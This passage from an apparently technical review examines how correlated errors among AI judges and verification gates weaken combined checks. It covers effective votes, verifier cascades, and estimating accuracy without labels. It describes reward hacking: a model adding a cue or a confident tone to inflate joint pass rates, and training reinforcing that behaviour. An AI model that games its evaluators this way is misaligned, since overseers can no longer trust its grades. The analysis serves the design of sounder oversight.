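| Neither passes it | 25% | 40% |
| Pass rate of each judge | 50% | 50% |
| Label passes if both must pass | 25% | 40% |
| Label passes if either may pass | 75% | 60% |
| Label passes if the judges agree | 50% | 80% |

The summaries haven't made any answer more correct, but if both judges must pass an answer, the label's pass rate rises from 25% to 40%. If a pass earns $200, the expected fee rises from $50 to $80. Under a rule that counts a case as settled whenever the judges agree, the share of settled cases rises from 50% to 80%. An audit that compared each judge's pass rate with and without the cue would find no difference.

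Real judges' agreement can depend on something equally superficial. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) used three AI models to score writing by 32 others. When each judge wrote its own scoring guide, the correlation between their scores was only about 0.24. Giving the judges the same headings, such as "style" and "structure", but no shared criteria restored 62% of the total agreement. Elsewhere in the study, two judges gave 9.9 and 9.3 out of 10 to a polished pitch for a type of tutoring business that China had banned in 2021.

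The headings were in the judges' instructions, not in the answers, and the study did not hold pass rates fixed. It therefore shows that a shared cue can raise agreement, but it does not show that separate audits would miss the effect.

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, prove a related result for large panels of judges. The hidden fact in their result is an item's correct label instead of the presence of a cue. Each judge passes half the items whether the correct label is 0 or 1. The votes split roughly evenly when the correct label is 0, while most judges vote the same way when it is 1, but they are as likely to agree on a fail as on a pass.

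A method that assumes the judges are independent given the correct label extracts no information from these votes, however many judges there are. If a method instead uses how lopsided the vote is, its error rate falls toward zero as the panel grows. A second theorem shows that even when each judge is better than chance, the method that assumes independence can have an error rate that does not fall to zero.

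### Shared errors and joint information

This failure differs from the more familiar problem of components that make the same mistakes. Suppose two judges each wrongly pass 10% of bad answers. Both pass a bad answer 1% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but 10% of the time if they always make the same mistakes. Auditing each judge separately gives the correct error rate of 10%, and the designer goes wrong only by multiplying the two rates. In Remark 8, the separate audits find no leakage at all, and the designer adds the two zeros and wrongly concludes that the combined label has no leakage either.

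Information theory has a name for each situation. *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (2010) uses "redundancy" for information that two sources both provide, as when both copy the same signal, and "synergy" for information they provide only together. The standard example of synergy is exclusive-or. As *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) explains, each input alone provides 0 bits of information about the output, while the two together provide 1 bit, enough to answer a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. In Remark 8, if honesty and deviation are equally likely, each component provides 0 bits about which occurred, and the pair provides 1 bit.

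Better audits of single components cannot remove this limit. Under the definition that Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) use in *Reconsidering unique information*, the separate relationships between each source and the fact of interest don't show whether synergy is present. An auditor may therefore know exactly how each component responds to a deviation and still not know what the components reveal together.

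The same correlation can involve both problems, depending on what the designer wants to learn. When the two judges in the cue example rely on the same summary, the second verdict is largely redundant as evidence about the quality of the answer. But whether the verdicts agree is also evidence about whether the cue is present, which neither verdict provides alone.

### How common is each problem?

Remark 8 proves that joint information can defeat separate audits. It doesn't show how often this happens, and Della Penna gives no estimate.

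Shared errors among AI judges are well documented. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. That rate was substantially higher for more accurate models and for models with the same developer or base architecture.

Using a different kind of judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language models and decision models, another type of judge, make correlated errors. The data could not separate possible causes, including shared training, unstated grading conventions and disagreement among the human raters, so some apparent errors may come from the human labels.

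In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), AI judges predicted the results of A/B tests, which compare two versions of something on real users. Judges that differed in model or prompt agreed with each other three to four times more strongly than with the real outcomes. A panel of 16 votes carried about as much information as 1.9 to 2.6 independent votes.

There is less evidence on joint information. Balasubramanian and colleagues combined the verdicts of six language models on three tasks and measured the accuracy of different methods.

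| Assumption about the judges' votes | Relevance of a passage | Toxicity of a comment | Accuracy of a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent given the correct label (weighted majority) | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Correlated in the same way for both labels | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Correlated in a way that depends on the label | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.68 |

Most of the improvement on relevance and toxicity came from allowing for any correlation between judges, which lets a method discount repeated evidence. Treating patterns of agreement as evidence in themselves added two more percentage points on those tasks and four on summaries. This suggests that real judges' verdicts, taken together, contain some information that the individual verdicts don't, although in these tasks it was about the correct label and not about an attempt to influence the grade.

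Joint information is the norm in randomly generated distributions. Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Dark Matter*, needed more than 1,000 random draws to find one system of eight normally distributed variables in which redundancy outweighed synergy. But real systems aren't random draws, and according to the study, it isn't known whether synergy is as dominant in them. *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* cites a model that described groups of about ten neurons in the retina well using only firing rates and pairwise correlations, though such models failed for larger groups.

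A pipeline's structure may be a better guide than these general results. Liardi and colleagues prove that synergy cannot outweigh redundancy if each variable depends directly on at most one other. Components that respond separately to a single fact, such as whether a code change is correct, meet this condition. Synergy can outweigh redundancy when one variable depends on several independent ones, as C2 depends on both C1 and the graded party's conduct. So a designer has more reason to worry about a peer that reads both the test results and the model's own summary than about one that reads only the code.

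Training can also make a rare pattern common. In the cue example, adding a summary raises the expected reward from 0.25 to 0.40 under the both-must-pass rule. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that raises reward, so a model that found the cue by chance would tend to use it more often. Composer learned to make broken tool calls in the same way.

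## How much do several checks protect when they share mistakes?

If a team knows exactly how often each component is wrong, the label's error rate depends on how many components must be wrong for the label to be wrong. If one mistake is enough, the label's error rate is at most the sum of the components' rates, even if the mistakes are dependent. This limit is called the union bound. If the label is wrong only when every component is wrong, its error rate is the product of the components' rates, which is much smaller, but only if the mistakes are independent. Without independence, the team can be sure only that the label is wrong no more often than its most accurate component.

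### One mistake or several

Most combining rules involve both calculations, because a label can be wrong by passing a bad change or by failing a good one. Suppose three checks each wrongly pass 10% of bad changes and wrongly fail 10% of good ones. If all three must pass a change, a bad change gets through only if all three are wrong, but a single mistake is enough to fail a good change. If a pass from any one check is enough, the reverse is true. Under a majority rule, a wrong label of either kind requires at least two mistakes.

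| Rule | Error in the label | Independent mistakes | Identical mistakes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All must pass | Bad change passes | 0.1% | 10% | 10% |
| All must pass | Good change fails | 27.1% | 10% | 30% |
| Any may pass | Bad change passes | 27.1% | 10% | 30% |
| Any may pass | Good change fails | 0.1% | 10% | 10% |
| Majority | Either | 2.8% | 10% | 15% |

A designer who wrongly assumes the checks are independent will estimate that the all-must-pass rule rejects 27.1% of good changes, when the true figure could be as high as 30%. The same assumption can make the designer underestimate the number of bad changes that get through by a factor of 100. Shared mistakes can also help, because the rule rejects only 10% of good changes if all three checks always fail the same ones.

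In the worst case, the majority is wrong on 15% of bad changes, although each check is wrong on only 10%. This happens when mistakes come in pairs. On 5% of bad changes only checks 1 and 2 are wrong, on another 5% only checks 1 and 3, and on another 5% only checks 2 and 3. The figure can't go higher, because each wrong majority requires at least two mistakes and the checks make only 30 mistakes per 100 bad changes. By the same count, a majority of any odd number of checks is wrong less than twice as often as the average check.

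Majority voting also amplifies the voters' tendency to be right or wrong. *VStress* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) simulated votes with random errors. When each vote was wrong 35% of the time, taking the majority of five raised accuracy from 66% to 77%. When each vote was wrong 65% of the time, it lowered accuracy from 36% to 24%. A check that is usually right can still be wrong more than half the time about one type of defect, and for that type a larger panel makes the label worse. In another simulation, a gain of 11 percentage points from voting shrank to zero as the errors became fully shared.

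### How far two checks overlap

For two checks, there is an exact formula. Let p1 and p2 be the probabilities that each check wrongly passes a bad change, and let ρ be the correlation between their mistakes. In Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, the probability that both checks wrongly pass it is:

p1·p2 + ρ·√(p1(1−p1))·√(p2(1−p2))

If two checks with error rates p1 and p2 make mistakes independently, both miss a bad change with probability p1·p2. Positively correlated mistakes raise that probability. With error rates of 10% and 5%, independent checks would let through 0.5% of bad changes. A correlation of 0.3 adds 0.3 × 0.300 × 0.218, or about 2.0 percentage points, where 0.300 and 0.218 are the standard deviations of the two checks' errors. Together, the correlated checks let through about 2.5% of bad changes, five times as many as independent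 checks would.

If the designer doesn't know the correlation, the separate error rates still set limits, named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet:

max(0, p1 + p2 − 1) ≤ P(both wrong) ≤ min(p1, p2)

In the example, the upper limit is 5%. The checks reach it if the weaker one makes every mistake that the better one makes, in which case the weaker check adds no protection. The correlation is then 0.69 rather than 1, because two checks with different error rates can't make identical sets of mistakes. A correlation of 0.3 is therefore about 43% of the maximum.

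The lower limit on how often two checks are both wrong is above zero only if their error rates add up to more than 100%, which happens with lenient judges. If two judges wrongly pass 70% and 60% of bad changes, they must both be wrong on at least 30% of them. Gorbett and colleagues found a positive lower limit for just over half of the pairs they formed from language models' yes-or-no answers, because the models said yes too readily.

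The overlap determines what share of the better check's mistakes the other check exposes by disagreeing. With error rates of 10% and 5%, that share is 90% if the errors are independent, about 51% if their correlation is 0.3, and zero at the maximum possible overlap.

All these rates are for bad changes only. A judge's error rate on bad changes can be much higher than its overall error rate. If a fifth of changes are bad and a judge is wrong on 5% of all changes, it may be wrong on as many as 25% of the bad ones.

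With three or more checks, the correlation between every pair doesn't determine how often all of them fail together. Suppose three checks each wrongly pass 10% of bad changes, and any two of them both wrongly pass 2%. All three pass 2% of bad changes if every pair's shared mistakes fall on the same changes, but none if each pair's fall on different changes. The error rates and pairwise correlations are the same in both cases. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that for three or more models, no statistic calculated from pairs can determine how often all of them are wrong at once.

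Designers who can't measure the joint failure rate can plan for the worst case. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) describes a security monitor that calculates an upper limit on the probability of a policy violation that holds whatever the correlations.

### What averaging removes

When the label is an average of scores instead of a vote, its error consists of a bias and random variation around it. The bias is the average of the judges' biases. If four judges overrate a change by 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0 points, their average overrates it by 0.1. Biases cancel only if some judges overrate and others underrate, so adding judges who lean the same way doesn't cancel them.

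Averaging does reduce random variation, but by less if the judges' errors are correlated. The variance of a sum is the sum of the separate variances plus twice the covariance of every pair. If k judges have the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their mean is therefore:

(σ²/k) × (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Nine independent judges would reduce the variance to 11% of a single judge's. With an average correlation of 0.39, nine judges reduce it only to 46%, and no number of judges can bring it below 39%. Dividing the variance for one judge by the variance for the panel gives the effective number of votes:

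k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

This is the number of independent judges whose average would vary as little as the panel's. The formula comes from the statistician Leslie Kish, who used it for survey samples. It measures only variation, so a panel with many effective votes can still have a large bias.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) examines which shared errors matter when a system chooses the answer with the highest average score. If the judges overrate every answer to a prompt by the same amount, the choice doesn't change. Shared errors do damage when they depend on the answer. For example, if every judge adds a point for a confident tone, a model can raise its average score by a point by sounding confident. Averaging cancels the part of the judges' errors on which they disagree, so close agreement among judges doesn't show that the remaining error is small. When the score sets a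 payment, overrating every answer equally also matters, because the client pays based on the score itself.

### Nine judges with two effective votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much a panel of AI judges loses when the judges' errors are correlated. The nine judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. In the main test, they read 1,000 pairs of sentences from the MNLI dataset and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated the most common human answer as correct.

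The average correlation between two judges' mistakes was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. The first five judges alone were equivalent to 1.96, and even an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6.

Kohli also simulated how accurate the panel would have been if the judges had voted independently. To account for some items being harder than others, Kohli sorted the items into three groups by how much the human annotators disagreed, measured each judge's pattern of mistakes in each group, and drew every vote separately from those patterns. The simulated panel was about 94% accurate, while the real panel reached 72.0%. Results were similar on three other sets of 1,000 items: SNLI, which uses the same task with different sentences; AlphaNLI, which asks which of two hypotheses explains a situation; and RewardBench,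 which asks which of two answers is better.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Panel's accuracy | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Predicted accuracy if independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |
| Best single judge's accuracy | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |

The best single judge matched the panel on MNLI and beat it on the other three datasets. A team can benefit from this only if it knows which judge is best, and finding out requires correct labels. On MNLI, removing any one of six judges made the panel slightly more accurate.

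All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of the MNLI items, and that answer was wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent judges with the same error rates would have been wrong on about 0.02% of such items. A designer who pays automatically whenever all the judges agree would therefore make mistakes hundreds of times more often than if the judges' errors were independent.

Some of these mistakes may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. All nine judges disagreed with the human majority on 51 items, and 36 of those came from the third of the dataset where people disagreed most. But ambiguity can't explain most of the correlation. The panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on 179 items where at least 80% of people gave the same answer. It had the fewest effective votes on RewardBench, whose answers don't depend on a human vote.

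Changing the wording of the prompt, the order of the options or the randomness of the judges' answers had almost no effect. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456 and lowered the effective votes to 1.94. The 16 votes in *The Judge Knows When It Knows* amounted to a similarly small number of effective votes.

#### Can a better rule recover the loss?

Kohli replaced the simple majority vote with methods that give better judges more weight. One used the correct labels to set the weights. Another, the Dawid–Skene method, inferred each judge's error pattern from the votes alone. At best, these methods closed 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges. A method that also accounted for correlations between judges closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but made the panel less accurate on AlphaNLI.

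Kohli concludes that the problem lies in the votes, not in the rule that combines them. The evidence is strong for the methods tested but doesn't cover every possible rule. Balasubramanian and colleagues, for example, gained accuracy on other tasks by modelling how judges' votes depend on each other.

A grader can also compare the reasoning behind the votes. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, arranged the written reasoning of several AI agents as a tree, with shared steps as the trunk and disagreements as branches. At each fork, another model compared the evidence for the competing branches instead of counting how many agents supported each. This method was about 3 percentage points more accurate than majority voting on average across four benchmarks. When the majority was wrong but at least one agent was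 right, it recovered the correct answer 65% of the time on one set of mathematics problems and 82% on another.

The models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the gain may differ for stronger ones. The method also needs at least one agent to have found the right answer, so it can't help when they all make the same mistake.

### Different families or better judges?

Models from different companies share many errors, so using judges from different companies doesn't make their errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. On a second set of questions, answered by 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9%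 of the questions that both got wrong, though the study found no public statement of any connection between them.

When a judge shares a model's mistake, it marks the wrong answer as correct. In the same study, judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, especially ones from the same company, and underrated models that were more accurate.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same bias with a measure of similarity that corrects for accuracy. The correction is necessary because two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions by chance. The measure takes the agreement beyond what chance would produce and divides it by the most that was possible:

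(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Nine judge models marked answers from 39 models, relying on their own knowledge. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the analysis controlled for the models' real accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67%. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model was more accurate, scoring 51% to the Qwen model's 41%.

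Goel and colleagues confirmed that more accurate models also tend to share more mistakes, so replacing a panel with better judges lowers the error rates but may raise the correlation. The formula for two checks shows which effect is larger. If two judges each wrongly pass 20% of bad changes, with a correlation of 0.2, they both pass 7.2%. If better judges each wrongly pass only 10%, they both pass 5.5% even if the correlation rises to 0.5. The better judges let fewer bad changes past both checks as long as their correlation stays below about 0.69.

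Gorbett and colleagues tested this trade-off on 15 open-weight models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. Two models judged the same fixed claims from five datasets, and the researchers counted how often both accepted a false one. They read each model's verdict with a probe, a simple classifier they trained on the model's internal activations. One probe used the difference between the average activations for true and false claims, and the other used logistic regression.

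| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Average-difference probe: correlation of errors | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Average-difference probe: both accept a false claim | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic probe: correlation of errors | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Logistic probe: both accept a false claim | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Pairing models from different families reliably made their errors less correlated but hardly changed how often both models were wrong. With the logistic probe, that rate rose slightly, partly because two families contained only one model each, and these less accurate models could appear only in mixed pairs. When the researchers excluded them, the rate with the logistic probe was 8.4% for both same-family and mixed pairs. With the other probe, it was still lower for mixed pairs, at 8.9% compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs.

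The formula shows why the benefit is so small. In the comparison without the two single-model families, the models' separate error rates would have produced 4.9 points of the average-difference probe's 9.8% even if their errors were independent, and correlation added the other 4.9. Mixing families reduced the correlation part to 3.8 points but left the other part at about 5. The choice of pair mattered far more, since joint acceptance ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs and datasets.

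Picking the two models with the least correlated errors could give less protection than picking another pair. On a dataset of simple factual claims, that pair jointly accepted 4.9% of false claims, while the best pair accepted 0.6%. The models in the least correlated pair had higher error rates, which outweighed the benefit of failing on different claims.

Kohli, by contrast, concludes that progress depends on models that differ in how they process information. Kohli estimates that halving the average correlation would raise the panel from 2.2 to 3.5 effective votes and close roughly half the accuracy gap. But Kohli's results don't support choosing judges by family. In each of the three most correlated pairs, the two judges came from different companies, and a panel with only the best judge from each family had 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the full panel. The best judges tended to make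 mistakes on the same hard items.

The two studies therefore agree that a different brand is weak evidence of independence. They differ on how much a real fall in correlation would help, which depends partly on how accurate the judges already are. If two judges each wrongly pass 1% of bad changes and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both will pass 0.37% of bad changes, compared with 0.01% if their errors were independent. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 would cut these joint failures by about 27%, compared with the 9% reduction that Gorbett and colleagues observed at higher error rates. Improving accuracy therefore helps more than adding diversity when judges are mediocre, but diversity becomes relatively more valuable as they improve.

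Chen's results fit this view. On a hard set of questions, majority voting among three models was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the best of the three, across all 455 possible groups from a pool of 15, because weaker models outvoted the strong one. But groups of different models with similar accuracy were on average 2.7 points more accurate than repeated answers from the single best model. The different models' errors had a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.80 for the repeated answers. On a mathematics benchmark where the different models' errors were more correlated, the advantage shrank to 2.0 points and was not statistically significant.

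### Checks in series

Many pipelines use an all-must-pass rule, returning an answer only if every gate in a series accepts it. If the gates' mistakes were independent, each gate would remove the same fraction of the remaining wrong answers. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) shows why later gates usually remove a smaller fraction.

Suppose three gates check 100 wrong answers in turn, and each gate would pass 30% of the full set on average. Of these answers, 80 contain obvious mistakes, which each gate passes with probability 0.15, and 20 contain subtle mistakes, which each gate passes with probability 0.90. About 12 obvious and 18 subtle mistakes survive the first gate. Most of these 30 survivors are subtle, so the second gate passes 60% of them, leaving about 18. The third gate passes more than 80% of those. About 15 wrong answers remain after all three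 gates, compared with fewer than 3 if each gate had passed 30% of whatever reached it.

In this example, the gates' verdicts are independent for any particular answer but correlated across wrong answers, because passing one gate is evidence that the mistake is subtle. The wrong answers that reach later gates are therefore harder to catch, even though the gates don't copy each other or get worse.

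Han replaces the two types of mistake with a continuous range, in which each wrong answer has its own probability α of passing a gate. The share of wrong answers that pass all k gates is the average of α^k, which is larger than the k-th power of the average α when α varies and k > 1. Han calculates the consequences for a system in which half of the original answers are wrong, each gate passes 30% of wrong answers and all correct ones, and the correlation between two gates' verdicts on a wrong answer is 0.3.

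| Number of gates | Share of returned answers that are wrong, if gates are independent | The same share with a correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 8.7% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% |

A team that tests one gate and extrapolates won't notice the error, because the single-gate figures are equal. At five gates, the team will expect 0.24% of returned answers to be wrong, but the real figure is 4.7%, about 20 times as high. At ten gates, the real figure is about 3,000 times as high as expected.

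#### The blind-spot ceiling

In the table, every wrong answer would eventually fail some gate, but adding gates can't remove mistakes that every gate misses. Suppose 500 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and the gates can never detect 50 (10%) of the wrong ones. A very long series of gates would remove the other 450 and return 550 answers, of which 50, or 9.1%, are wrong. The reliability of the returned answers therefore can't rise above 90.9%, a limit Han calls a blind-spot ceiling.

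Extra gates can also do harm if they sometimes reject correct answers. In another of Han's examples, each gate passes 67% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones on average. The share of surviving answers that are correct rises from 69.0% with one gate to 78.7% with five, then falls to 62.3% with 20. In this example, correct answers that pass almost every gate are rarer than wrong answers that do, so a long series removes correct answers faster than the remaining wrong ones. If the gates' errors were independent, nearly every answer that passed all 20 would be correct.

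The correlation takes little work to estimate. A team collects wrong answers from the model it will grade and runs the verifier twice on each one. If the two verdicts match more often than the verifier's average pass rate would explain, its mistakes depend on the answer. The wrong answers must come from that model because a verifier can be good at catching mistakes in general and still miss the ones that model tends to make. Han cites a study by Tsui in which 14 open models missed an average of 64.5% of their own errors but caught the same errors when someone else presented them.

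The ceiling is much harder to estimate. Han compares a verifier that always passes the same 10% of wrong answers with one that passes those answers 97% of the time. With repeated checks, the second can approach 100% reliability, while the first can never exceed 90.9%. The two are almost indistinguishable with five verdicts per answer, and Han needed 50 to tell them apart.

All of Han's experiments use simulated data. They show that the method recovers the correlation and failure rates set in the simulation, but not that real verifiers follow the model. The theory also assumes that all gates have the same probability of passing a given wrong answer. This assumption fits five queries to the same peer model better than it fits the coding example, where the hidden tests, audit, peer report and survival record miss different errors. A mixed series like that should do better than the table suggests,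 but we can't tell from the theory how much better.

There is evidence that large groups of models share blind spots. Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including the leading models of mid-2026, and all of them failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%). A standard statistical model that matched the correlation between each pair of models predicted that all would fail on only 2.3%. This shortfall grew with the size of the group, as it would if every model failed on a few problems while errors on the rest were more scattered. Chen also tested 18 models on 63 difficult programming problems, and all of them failed on the same 5. These counts are small, so the exact rates are uncertain. The results also concern models that answer questions, not judges that grade answers.

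Question format also made a large difference. Chen gave models 79 graduate-level science questions with and without multiple-choice options. With the options, every question was answered correctly by at least one model. Without them, all the models were wrong on 10 of the 79. When many models guess from a list, at least one will get almost any question right, so a team that tests its judges on multiple-choice questions may miss blind spots that appear when the judges grade open-ended work.

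## Can the accuracy of the parts be estimated from how often they agree?

The calculations so far use each component's error rate, and measuring an error rate requires correct labels. In the coding example, a maintainer needs hours to establish them, while comparing the components' verdicts on the same changes takes almost no effort. Accurate sources should agree with each other more often than inaccurate ones, so a designer can sometimes estimate their accuracy from agreement alone if they make mistakes independently. If they share mistakes, the usual methods count the resulting agreement as evidence of accuracy and overrate those sources.

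### Learning accuracy without labels

The best-known method, published by Dawid and Skene in 1979, starts from a rough guess at the correct labels, such as the majority vote. It scores each source against those guesses, uses the scores to weight the votes, makes new guesses from the result, and repeats until the scores and guesses settle. *Semi-Supervised Aggregation of Dependent Weak Supervision Sources With Performance Guarantees* (Mazzetto, Sam and colleagues, 2021) explains that this can work because, when people answer independently, how often they agree gives information about how reliable they are.

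In *Data Programming* (2016), Ratner, De Sa and colleagues used the same idea to replace hand labelling. A user writes short programs, called labelling functions, that each label part of the data by a crude rule. To find sentences that describe a gene causing a disease, one function might look up the pair in a database and another might look for certain wording. A statistical model uses unlabelled sentences to estimate each function's accuracy, and the functions' combined labels are then used to train a classifier. Ratner and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, the classifier improves with more unlabelled examples at the same rate as it normally would with labelled ones.

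The basic version assumes that the functions' errors are conditionally independent given the true label. The 2016 system also let users declare exceptions, but Balasubramanian and colleagues note that methods for combining AI judges still typically rely on conditional independence.

### Three sources, two of them related

With three sources, we can do the calculation by hand. Suppose half of all code changes are good. We write +1 for "good" and −1 for "bad", for the truth and for each source's vote. A source's accuracy score, a, is the average product of its vote and the truth. This equals its accuracy minus its error rate, so a source that is right 80% of the time has a = 0.6.

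Nobody can observe a without knowing the truth. But anyone can observe E12, the average of source 1's vote multiplied by source 2's, which is how often they agree minus how often they disagree. If the errors are independent given the truth, and each source is equally accurate on good and bad changes, then E12 = a1·a2, and likewise for the other pairs. Multiplying E12 by E13 gives a1²·a2·a3, and dividing by E23 = a2·a3 leaves a1². Therefore:

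a1 = √(E12·E13/E23)

The negative square root would fit the votes equally well, so the method also has to assume that the sources are better than chance.

Suppose all three sources are 80% accurate. If their errors are independent, every E is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and the formula correctly gives 0.6. Now suppose sources 1 and 2 share some errors, which raises E12 to 0.60, while source 3's errors are still independent of theirs.

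| | Independent errors | Sources 1 and 2 share errors |
|---|---|---|
| E12 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| E13 and E23 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Estimated accuracy of sources 1 and 2 | 80% | 89% |
| Estimated accuracy of source 3 | 80% | 73% |
| Real accuracy of each source | 80% | 80% |
| Estimated accuracy of the majority vote | 90% | 93% |
| Real accuracy of the majority vote | 90% | 86% |

The dependence in this example is not extreme. Sources 1 and 2 are both wrong on 10% of changes, compared with 4% if their errors were independent. This is a correlation of 0.375, slightly below the average Kohli measured among nine AI judges. If sources 1 and 2 are AI judges and source 3 is a human auditor, the designer will conclude that the auditor is the least accurate of the three. When both judges disagree with the auditor, the method estimates a 96% probability that the judges are right, when it is actually 64%.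 If judge 2 copied judge 1, the method would estimate that both judges are 100% accurate and the auditor 68%.

Collecting more votes would not reveal the mistake, because three independent sources with accuracies of about 89%, 89% and 73% would produce exactly the same pattern of votes as the related ones.

Gorbett and colleagues tested this on real models, using the Dawid–Skene method to estimate the error rates of pairs of models without labels. The lower of the two error rates should be a ceiling on how often both models accept a false claim. On a dataset of film reviews, the actual rate of joint errors exceeded the estimated ceiling for 51 of 78 pairs. On simple factual claims, it exceeded the ceiling for only 9 of 105 pairs. These counts are for the models' direct yes-or-no answers.

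### What medicine learned from imperfect reference tests

Medical researchers often have to evaluate a new test for a disease that no existing test can diagnose with certainty. One solution is a composite reference standard, a hybrid label that combines several imperfect tests by a fixed rule to decide who counts as ill. Researchers then measure the new test's sensitivity (the share of ill people it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy people it clears) against that label.

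Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, derive formulas for the resulting bias. In their main example, 10% of people are ill, and the new test has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%. Each of two reference tests detects 60% of ill people and clears 95% of healthy ones. If all errors are independent given the person's true condition, the formulas give these results:

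| How the study decides who is ill | Apparent sensitivity of the new test | Apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One reference test is positive | 56% | 86% |
| Both are positive ("and" rule) | 85% | 85% |
| Either is positive ("or" rule) | 49% | 88% |
| The second reference test settles disagreements between the new test and the first | 94% | 89% |

Among 1,000 people, the "or" rule labels 172 as ill, but 88 of them are healthy. The new test is correctly negative for most of those 88, but each of these results counts as a missed case. The "and" rule labels only 38 people as ill, nearly all of them correctly, but it also labels 64 ill people as healthy. When the new test detects them, those correct results count as false alarms. Both rules make the new test look worse than it is. The "or" rule mainly lowers its apparent sensitivity, while the "and" rule lowers its apparent sensitivity and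 specificity by about 5 percentage points each.

In the coding example, a bad change corresponds to an ill patient. An all-must-pass label is then an "or" rule, because one failed check is enough to call a change bad. A team that tests a new judge against such a label may conclude that the judge misses many bad changes, when many of those changes are good and the label is wrong.

Dependence can bias the estimate in either direction, making the new test look better than it is if it shares the reference's errors and worse if it avoids them. The single reference test, for example, is positive for 60 ill people and 45 healthy ones, and the new test detects 54 of the 60. If the new test also gives false alarms on all 45 healthy people, its apparent sensitivity is 99 out of 105, or 94%. If it gives false alarms on none of them, its apparent sensitivity is 54 out of 105, or 51%. Its real sensitivity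 and specificity are 90% in both cases.

*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a constructed example in which a modest correlation between two tests inflates the estimated sensitivity of one of them. The reference test detects half of all ill people and never gives a false alarm. A new test with a true sensitivity of 80% also scores 80% against this reference if the two tests are independent among ill people. If their correlation among ill people is 0.4, the new test scores 96%, although its true sensitivity is still 80%. It detects only 64% of the ill people the reference misses, but the study doesn't count those people as ill.

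The last row of the table describes discrepant analysis, which resembles the common practice of saving auditors' time by having people review only the cases where two automated judges disagree. Discrepant analysis comes closest to the truth in this example, and Subtil and colleagues found it was often the least biased method when errors were independent. But the US Food and Drug Administration considers it inappropriate for estimating sensitivity and specificity, and other critics object that the new test helps decide the answers used to grade it. The procedure also accepts every case on which the first two tests agree, so nobody examines the errors they share.

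### Modelling the dependence

An obvious response is to drop the assumption of independence and estimate the dependence as well. The difficulty is that different patterns of dependence can explain the same votes. Add a fourth source to the earlier example, also 80% accurate and independent of the rest. The designer now has a warning sign, because the estimate of source 1's accuracy is 89% when calculated with sources 2 and 3 but 80% with sources 3 and 4. But two explanations fit all the votes exactly:

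- All four sources are 80% accurate, and sources 1 and 2 share errors.
- Sources 1 and 2 are 89% accurate with independent errors, while sources 3 and 4 are 73% accurate and share errors.

If sources 1 and 2 are AI judges and sources 3 and 4 are human auditors, the votes don't show which pair to distrust. Subtil and colleagues cite Albert and Dodd, who found a similar problem with medical tests. Models with different dependence structures fitted the data equally well but gave different accuracy estimates.

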